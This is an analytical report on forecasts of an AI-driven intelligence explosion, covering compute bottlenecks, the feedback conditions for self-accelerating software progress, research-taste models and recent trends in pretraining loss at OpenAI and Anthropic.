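Kwa's figure is the lowest because it applies Greenblatt's newer exponent directly to the overall pace, without setting aside the part of progress that comes from larger training runs. The AI Futures Project's figure is Redwood Research's reading of its model. Anthropic's comes from its statement that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, and its staff had put that uplift at about 4. Redwood Research doubts this, and by its formula a fortyfold uplift would make overall progress more than five times as fast. But the formula is sensitive to its exponent, and Redwood Research's figure of 5.3 would be 3.7 with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 with an exponent of 0.3.

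### The dispute over the compute bottleneck

All these conversions assume that more labour keeps helping when compute is fixed. Sceptics reply that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and that once they run them as efficiently as possible, adding more researchers doesn't help.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines Epoch AI's quantitative version of this objection. Epoch AI cited an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same held for AI research, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold on today's computers. Other economic estimates imply maximum speed-ups of about 2 to 100 times.

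Forethought gives several reasons to distrust these numbers. The studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers would also become smarter and faster. Studies of longer periods find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to use whatever is abundant. Fast AI workers might reorganise in weeks, where a factory may take years.

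Researchers with time to spare could also use less compute by running smaller and better-designed experiments. And when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Forethought adds that AI can be improved in several ways, some of which need few large experiments, and that companies will choose whichever is least constrained.

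Forethought's other argument is that a ceiling below 10 is implausible, given how much abundant labour could do. This argument is weaker because it rests on judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. It thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, so it expects that compute would not seriously slow an explosion until its late stages. Even so, it estimates only a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

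The industry's growth is some evidence against the simplest form of the objection. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year since 2010, while staff at the leading companies grew two- or threefold a year in the mid-2020s. If labour and compute were strong complements, compute growing this much faster than staff should have left companies with more chips than their researchers could use, yet researchers still want more. A sceptic can answer that experiments have also become larger, so a company may have far more compute but run hardly any more experiments.

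AI workers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company that gains research labour this way may have less compute left to test the resulting ideas, unless it adds chips quickly enough.

### Four companies and two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ in AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. For each they estimated the number of employees, average pay, the price of renting compute and the amount of research compute. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, then

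ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant

so σ is the slope of the line that relates the mix of inputs to their relative price. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, which makes labour and compute good substitutes.

A second version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, not just compute. It divides research compute by the compute in a frontier training run to get the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and these experiments was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour and experiments appear to be strict complements.

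The two versions give different elasticities because compute became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. Suppose that wages and staff stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the company buys 100 times as much. Measured in compute, the company has responded strongly to the lower price, and the implied elasticity is 2. But suppose frontier models have also become 100 times as large. A frontier-sized experiment now costs ten times as much as before, and the same purchases cover exactly as many experiments per researcher. Measured in experiments, the company has not responded to the higher price at all, so the implied elasticity is 0.

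The data don't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, so any adjustment could show up only in headcount. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The one-third ratio is also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. The error would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

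The first estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It stays well above 1 when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind, for which they have the best pay data. But it falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices another way. A value below 1 would imply a ceiling, though the margin of error includes 1. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

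The past decade gives some reason to doubt that research labor and compute are strict complements. Forethought points out that training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the number of frontier-sized experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. It should have slowed if progress required these experiments in fixed proportion to research labor.

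Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, conclude that the evidence is mixed and that the answer depends on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve these extrapolations. Whitfill and Wu's second version can account for this. If a company can learn as much from a run a thousandth the size of its largest model, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A fixed advantage like this would not change their estimate of σ. But if AI researchers keep finding ways to learn from smaller runs, their labour replaces compute, even in the version that looks least favourable to an explosion.

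Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more simply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey could help estimate a, but it would be little help in estimating σ. Doubling the researchers would multiply progress by 1.41 under Cobb-Douglas and by 1.38 with the stronger complements in the first table, and that difference is too small for managers to judge. Only experiments with much larger changes could reveal a ceiling.

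### Weak links

The compute bottleneck is one case of a wider argument about growth. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares production to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. Computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Growth therefore accelerates only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

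*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this into a model of the whole economy. Automation raises growth by giving tasks to machines, which improve faster than people. But the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the slow tasks, or weak links, limit overall growth. According to a summary by Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, AI may still produce explosive growth in this model, but about 75 years later than without weak links. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that output in the model is only 4% higher by 2040.

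The same logic applies to AI research, but those dates do not, because AI research has far fewer kinds of task than an economy and researchers do most of them on computers. Suppose a researcher needs the results of every task in fixed proportions, and AI makes half of the work instantaneous. The researcher can move the time saved to the other half, so labour uplift is at most 2. If AI does 90% of the work instantaneously, the limit is 10, and at 99% it is 100. Weak links therefore keep the speedup small for a long time, and it rises steeply as AI automates the last few tasks.

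How soon that happens depends on how quickly the remaining human work shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of complementary tasks and assumes that each technological advance reduces the share only people can do. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it covers only labour. Chan and colleagues think hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, but note that there are no data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they will slow the rest.

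The uncertainty about compute would remain even if AI did all of the research. Forethought estimates that such AI would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was between 2020 and 2024, with a median of 8. The estimate is based partly on surveys of researchers and a Cobb-Douglas model.

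## When does the speedup feed on itself?

Forethought's eightfold speedup is the starting pace. Progress then gets faster if better software raises research productivity faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find, and slows down if productivity rises more slowly than that.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two AIs need 3 months for the first and four AIs need 4.5 months for the second, so progress slows even though the number of AIs keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and the infinite series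 adds up to 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

### The feedback condition

Economists have a standard growth model for this. Let S be software efficiency and R research input. Then

growth rate of S = k × R^q × S^(−b)

where k is a constant. The exponent q measures how much extra research input helps. At q = 0.6, doubling the input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, and not twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and share a fixed supply of experiment compute. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At b = 0.5, each doubling of S cuts the pace by 29% if the research input stays the same.

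While people do the research, R grows when companies hire. Once AI does it, R depends on S. If R grows in proportion to S^e, then substituting S^e for R gives

growth rate of S = constant × S^(eq − b)

Growth accelerates only if e × q is greater than b. If the two are equal, S grows exponentially at a steady rate. In general, each doubling of S takes 2^(b − e × q) times as long as the one before.

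The exponent e measures how much a gain in capability speeds up research. If doubling efficiency only lets the company run twice as many copies of the same AI, e is 1. It is lower if the improvements help mainly with things other than research, and higher if they also make each copy a better researcher.

The returns to software research, r, equal q/b. When the number of human researchers and software efficiency, S, each grow at a constant rate, R^q and S^b must grow at the same rate to keep the growth rate of S constant, so S doubles q/b times whenever R doubles. Cumulative research input then doubles as often as R, so r is also the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. The feedback condition is e × r > 1, which becomes r > 1 when e = 1.

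The table shows two cases with q = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so r is 1.2 in both. The first doubling takes one month.

| | e = 1 | e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 7% shorter | 6% longer |
| Time for 10 doublings (a thousandfold gain) | 7.5 months | 13 months |
| Time for 20 doublings (a millionfold gain) | 11 months | 36 months |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | 15 months | no finite time |

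Acceleration therefore takes more than an r above 1. With these values of q and b, e must be above 0.83. For example, if software efficiency triples from one model to the next, the research force must become at least 2.5 times as productive. The two cases would be hard to tell apart early on, since the first three doublings take 2.8 months in one and 3.2 months in the other.

Nothing real can double infinitely many times, so physical limits would stop the doublings in the e = 1 column well before the fifteenth month. Software can also improve a lot even if each doubling takes longer than the last. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35% longer than the one before. Software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, which Forethought thinks is roughly comparable to the current yearly gain from software and hardware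 together.

### Estimates from past research

Economists use this growth model to explain why income per person grew at a roughly constant rate through the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose exponentially. Bloom and colleagues applied it to many separate technologies in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). An explosion is still possible when ideas get harder to find, because r can remain well above 1, and computer chips are the best-known example of this.

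| Field | Estimate of r | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Epoch AI |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | Epoch AI |
| Programs that solve logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| Typical algorithm across computer science | about 4 | Forethought |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 | Tom Davidson |
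| Computing hardware, longer period | about 7 | Tom Davidson |

Forethought puts most weight on computer vision, which has the best data among the fields close to modern AI. Epoch AI compared the growth in the number of vision researchers with the fall in the compute needed to train an image recognition system to a given standard. Its 5th to 95th percentile range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even on the best estimate, r could be above or below 1. The figure for a typical algorithm is much rougher. It is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, neither of which counts the people who improved the algorithms.

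These estimates measure efficiency and mostly leave out new abilities. Forethought thinks methods applied after pretraining could raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities could plausibly double it again, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for r. But past research also had a growing supply of compute, which a purely software-driven explosion would lack, so Forethought lowers the range to 0.5 to 2.

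Davidson and Houlden's follow-up paper for Forethought, published in August 2025, works through the corrections one at a time.

| Correction | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch AI's estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better models are worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Methods applied after pretraining bring further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Larger hardware no longer opens up new easy ideas | 1.7 |
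| Returns worsen as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large corrections happen to cancel, and the evidence for those corrections is uneven. To correct for the effect of larger hardware, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of efficiency in image recognition. OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI found that it doubled every 9 months. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16. The last correction assumes that r falls linearly to zero as software approaches its limits. Because the result is so uncertain, they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

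The jump from 1.4 to 2.8 amounts to an estimate of e. Davidson and Houlden measure software in equivalent copies, so an improvement "doubles" software if it speeds up AI progress as much as running twice as many copies would. In that unit, e is 1 by definition, and the value of better models goes into r instead. They ask how many doublings of copies would be as useful as a model trained with twice the effective compute. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on 2.

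The forecast depends on how many doublings of copies one doubling of effective compute is worth. If it were worth only one, the final r would be 0.6 and progress would slow down. The break-even value is about 1.7, almost exactly what the machine learning experiments suggest.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r from efficiency gains alone, without counting better models, and get 1 to 2. They take this as a sign that the main result is robust. But this estimate leaves out the three downward corrections in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6. So on their own assumptions, an explosion depends on AI getting better at research, not just more efficient to run.

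### Forethought's forecast

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens once AI does all the research, with compute held constant. They draw r and the initial speedup from their ranges, and the distance to the limits of software from a range of 6 to 16 factors of ten. In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress at recent rates happen in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years do.

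Davidson and Houlden also put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%, but that is a separate estimate from the 60% above. Much of the compression comes from the initial speedup. They assume that software has supplied half of recent progress, so software progress at 8 times the old pace makes overall progress 4 times as fast even with no growth in compute. A company that held this pace without accelerating would make four years of progress in one. In the median case, progress accelerates only briefly, because r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after about a sixth of the distance to the limits, or just under two orders of magnitude.

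The distance to the limits is the weakest input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to do all the research takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. Matching human efficiency would then cut training computation by four orders of magnitude, give or take two. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for gains beyond human efficiency, because the brain learns from little data for its size, much of what people learn is irrelevant to their work, and biology restricts how the brain can be wired. They acknowledge that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

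Training time is another possible obstacle, since a company can't use a better design until it has trained a model on it. Forethought answers that the company could use some of the efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for instance, could cut a training run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. When Davidson and Houlden add this to their simulations, progress accelerates more slowly but the forecast hardly changes.

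A commenter on the August paper objected that Forethought does not stress enough how crude its estimates are. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers. But the corrections to r support the objection, because a modest change to any of several judgements moves the median from acceleration to slowdown.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model, published in December 2025, centres on research taste and does not convert better models into copies. Research taste covers setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then reaches the research taste of the best human researchers, and finally improves itself without them. Faster coding helps less and less along the way because the company runs short of compute for experiments,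 while better taste keeps helping because it gets more out of each experiment.

The project asks whether taste could sustain an explosion by itself, with no extra compute and no further gains in coding, and calls this a "taste-only singularity". The answer depends on three estimates:

- how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
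- how fast ideas get harder to find

The first two together determine how many times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, which is e in the notation above. Progress in this model is proportional to taste, so q is 1 and a taste-only singularity happens if e is greater than b.

In the median case, the research speedup doesn't feed on itself, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. But the doublings get shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shorten at least as quickly as in the project's earlier forecast for *AI 2027*. Without a taste-only singularity, a company can still reach superintelligence through growing compute and better coding, but more slowly.

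Research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, is a better guide to e than the number of copies, because a company short of compute needs that skill most from its researchers. Taste is hard to measure, and the project had no direct record of AI's taste. It therefore estimated the rate of improvement from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed how their model predicts when coding will be automated. The model had relied on METR's time horizons, but they now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the speedup that AI gives to a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every 5 months, and that automated coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. A simple extrapolation reaches an uplift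 of 20 in about 21 months.

The August update also included new evidence on taste from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results on research tasks with checkable answers. Lifland made the estimated rate of improvement in taste about 10% higher and raised the estimated advantage of a top researcher over a median one from 3.7 to 4. Both changes make acceleration more likely. The project also began simulating training runs explicitly, which made very fast explosions less likely.

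The largest change in the forecast came in November, after METR's assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that makes human researchers redundant to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that much detail is itself a problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers an alternative with 8. The simpler model leaves out full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, and assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at the rates of early 2026. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and in most simulations research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher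 by 2035. This suggests that predicting very capable AI does not require the most uncertain part of the AI Futures Model, although predicting an early and abrupt explosion does.

### More copies or better researchers?

We can estimate q/b from past research by people, but we can learn little about e that way. The data come from companies and universities that hired more people of about the same ability. Those researchers did not become several times more able whenever the software they were studying doubled in efficiency. An explosion would bring in researchers better than any in the data.

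This is why critics worry about treating better AI as equivalent to more copies. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model that OpenAI released in 2019, would contribute almost nothing to AI research. But an AI that had absorbed the whole research literature might easily see connections that no number of ordinary researchers would find. Ideas that had become hard for people to find might be easy for this AI, so the past rate at which ideas got harder to find would no longer apply.

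The conversion is easier to defend for small steps. A company only needs to know how many average researchers equal one who is slightly better than average, not how many equal a genius. Suppose the answer is three, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If every further step in ability brings another factor of 1.5, the model gives the right pace even when the number of equivalent copies becomes absurd, because "a billion copies" is then just a label for much better researchers.

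This defence assumes that each step is worth as much as the last. Steps beyond the human range might be worth more, because the first researcher to reach a new level finds its easy ideas untouched. They might be worth less if even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experiments. Forethought's median values imply that ten times the effective compute makes AI researchers advance the field four times as fast, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. Nobody has yet tested that figure on AI systems that do the whole job of a researcher.

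### Problems with the data

In a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in November 2025 that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. Estimates of r need a measure of research input, and every available measure misses something. Counting papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which came from computer vision. A total of staff and compute at AI companies omits the academic research that the companies use. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company inputs, so including them would lower the growth of the total and raise the estimate of r.

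The output data are no better. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume that software progressed at a constant pace. The arrival of reasoning models may have changed that pace.

Ho and Whitfill weaken the case for an explosion most by accounting for compute. Each year between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model training improved about threefold. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up two thirds of the research input, which puts r just under 1. In a software-only explosion, compute would stop growing, and under a Cobb-Douglas function only labour's one-third share would still contribute to growth in research input. This divides r by three and puts all their estimates below 1, including those for vision and reinforcement learning.

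Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter for the same reason, since past progress did not depend on a growing number of frontier-sized experiments. If they divided r by three instead, their final estimate would be about 0.5. So the dispute over compute affects the size of the initial speedup and could also determine whether the speedup feeds on itself.

This applies to an explosion with no new chips. But companies are adding compute quickly, so they can keep accelerating with a lower r.

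### Too many researchers at once

The growth model also assumes that extra research input always helps by the same proportion, however much a company already has. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. However many of today's engineers worked on a robot factory, they could not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. AI research has similar delays, since each training run includes computations that must wait for earlier ones.

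Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research a company can usefully do at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise this ceiling. If it rises at least as fast as the research input, the usual condition for an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology improves, an explosion happens later and more gradually. If it rises only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

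Historical estimates of r cannot distinguish these possibilities, since human research workforces rarely grew fast enough to reach the ceiling. AI workers may start with a much higher ceiling, because new copies share the same knowledge and need no training. But Trammell notes that raising the ceiling once does not remove it. The objection is strongest against models that rely on ever more copies, and weaker if each AI becomes a better researcher, since that raises output without adding anyone to coordinate.

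### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think analysts have learned most of what they can from the existing statistics, and that experiments are now the best way forward. One experiment would retrain models with old and new algorithms on old and new data, to find out how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, an explosion driven by better algorithms looks less likely, unless AI can produce and filter the data itself. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they do, compute would be less of a bottleneck. Few organisations could afford the largest of these runs.

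Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents begin to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. The fixed period limits how far a group can use up the easy ideas, since running out of them would look like a failure to work in parallel.

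None of these experiments measures e. A direct test would give successive models the same research problems, experiment compute and deadline, and count how many copies of the older model it takes to match the newer one. Comparing that number with the gain in software efficiency between the two models would then provide an estimate of e. On some problems, perhaps no number of copies would be enough.

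## Does pretraining loss track the speedup?

Until someone runs such experiments, outsiders have to look for signs of faster research in the results that companies publish. One possible sign is the pretraining loss of their models, which AI companies used to keep secret. OpenAI published its record of these losses in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a post by its chief scientist, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. At both companies, loss fell faster in 2026 than before, and AI-assisted research is one possible reason.

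### What a falling loss means

OpenAI measures loss, which it calls log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct token. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026, which corresponds to 48%. A compression program can store likelier tokens in fewer bits, so it would need about 1.43 bits per token of this code with GPT-3.5 and about 1.06 with the newer model.

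Researchers like loss because it is smooth. A model that solves none of the problems on a hard benchmark scores zero whether it is close to solving them or nowhere near, but its loss still improves a little whenever its predictions do. Loss also follows compute closely enough to forecast. The usual formula is a power law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from small training runs. Researchers have forecast the loss of a run from experiments that used 300 times less compute. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the post that contains Anthropic's figures, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

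The power law relates loss to compute but doesn't specify what a small reduction in loss is worth, though many people have read it as a law of diminishing returns. If α is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the avoidable loss, and halving that loss takes about a thousand times the compute. Even a small reduction could matter a great deal, because most tokens in a program, such as a closing bracket, are easy to guess. Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on understanding what the program does, and that a better model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 10% to 90%. That could be the difference between a useless programmer and a good one, yet the average loss would fall by only 0.022.

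Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work into three parts: pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it provides tools for applying it. Loss measures only the first. It also doesn't reflect time spent thinking, since a model's written reasoning does not lower its perplexity. Two models built on the same pretrained network therefore have the same loss, even if one answers at once and the other can work on a problem for hours, running and correcting its own code.

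### OpenAI's case for loss

Pachocki argues that the many techniques companies apply to their models mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. If so, progress in compression limits how much intelligence the later techniques can harness. 机器之心 lists other advantages Pachocki sees in measuring compression. A single number covers a broad range of abilities and does not max out as benchmarks do. It may indicate abilities that nobody has thought to test. A company can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, which may carry risks of its own.

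Pachocki therefore proposes that companies set shared limits, using loss alongside other measures. Each company would promise to stay within a limit until it understood its models' behaviour, and could monitor it, well enough to go further.

OpenAI's history gives the idea some support. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Raschka is fascinated by how well loss still matches people's ratings of models at real work. However, 0.76 is easier to pick out in hindsight than in advance. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

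### The bend in early 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's 13 models for METR. They fitted two joined straight lines to the losses over time, leaving out the unreleased November model, and found that the trend bends in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before the bend and about 0.156 per year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor from 4 to 10. OpenAI would take about two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.70 at the new pace, compared with about a year and a half at the old one.

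Under the power law, if effective compute grows by the same factor every year, loss should fall by slightly less each year, which is the opposite of such a bend. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of the effective compute used to pretrain each new model has to grow more than seven times as fast. For example, effective compute that had been growing 1.5-fold a year would have to grow at least 18-fold a year.

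The factor of seven is too large to read as a software multiplier. By Cotra's square-root rule, a software multiplier of 7 requires a labour uplift of about 50, and in April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. OpenAI's uplift may differ, but it is unlikely to be that much higher.

A good part of the bend probably comes from how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved earlier. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that catching up could explain the whole bend. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud,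 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once pretraining worked again, OpenAI could have made several larger runs in quick succession with compute it already had. In that case, people would have done the research at an ordinary pace over two years, and the results would all have appeared in the loss curve within a few months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, only that any other explanation has to beat it.

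Anthropic's figures fit this explanation fairly well. Its loss, measured on different text, fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model then reached 0.225 in November, so the pace roughly doubled to about 0.043 a year. That may overstate the acceleration, because Anthropic had Mythos Preview for some time before releasing it, while the November model has no release date yet. According to Techkoll, METR also finds the acceleration less clear at Anthropic. It thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling.

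The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 5% fewer tokens, an equally good model has a loss about 0.05 higher, because each token carries more information. That would hide more than two years of progress at the old pace. An uncorrected change in 2024 could not have caused a bend in 2026, but it could have made the earlier years look flatter than they were.

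### Better data or better research?

Training data complicate the comparison further. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a small version of the experiment that Ho and Whitfill had called for. They took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using different combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. They had to compare the models by benchmark scores, because loss on a fixed text favors models whose training data resembled that text more.

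This matters for OpenAI's curve because the test text is code, and companies now put more weight on code in training. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts, and found that the three sets of losses correlated strongly. OpenAI's models may differ, but the choice of code is probably not the main reason for the bend.

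The work on data also suggests how AI could lower loss. Patel and Han cite Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different data and checking how well they perform. Such experiments need more patience than brilliance, but they also need compute, so the bottleneck applies to them too. Patel and Han warn that their own models were small and that careful data selection may matter less for large ones.

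### Similar loss, different ability

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure but objects to using loss as the basis for a limit. The main objection is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. The table lists losses alongside scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them. Only losses from the same company are comparable.

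| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, and they scored 15 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but permitted the more capable o3. Across the three Claude models, the score also rose by more than 10 points while the loss stayed the same.

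Loss and ability moved together more closely at Anthropic in 2026, but the same fall in loss still didn't always go with the same gain in ability. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the AECI score rose by 4.7 points while loss fell by 0.002. Between Fable 5.2 and the unreleased November model, the score rose by 6.9 points while loss fell by 0.012. The gain per unit of loss was about four times as large in the first case, though this ratio is rough because the losses are rounded.

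OpenAI's record shows the same mismatch over time. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong page begun in 2024, observes that the frontier's score on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that OpenAI's models drove the change. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. In 2026 its loss fell sharply, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's changed slope at that point.

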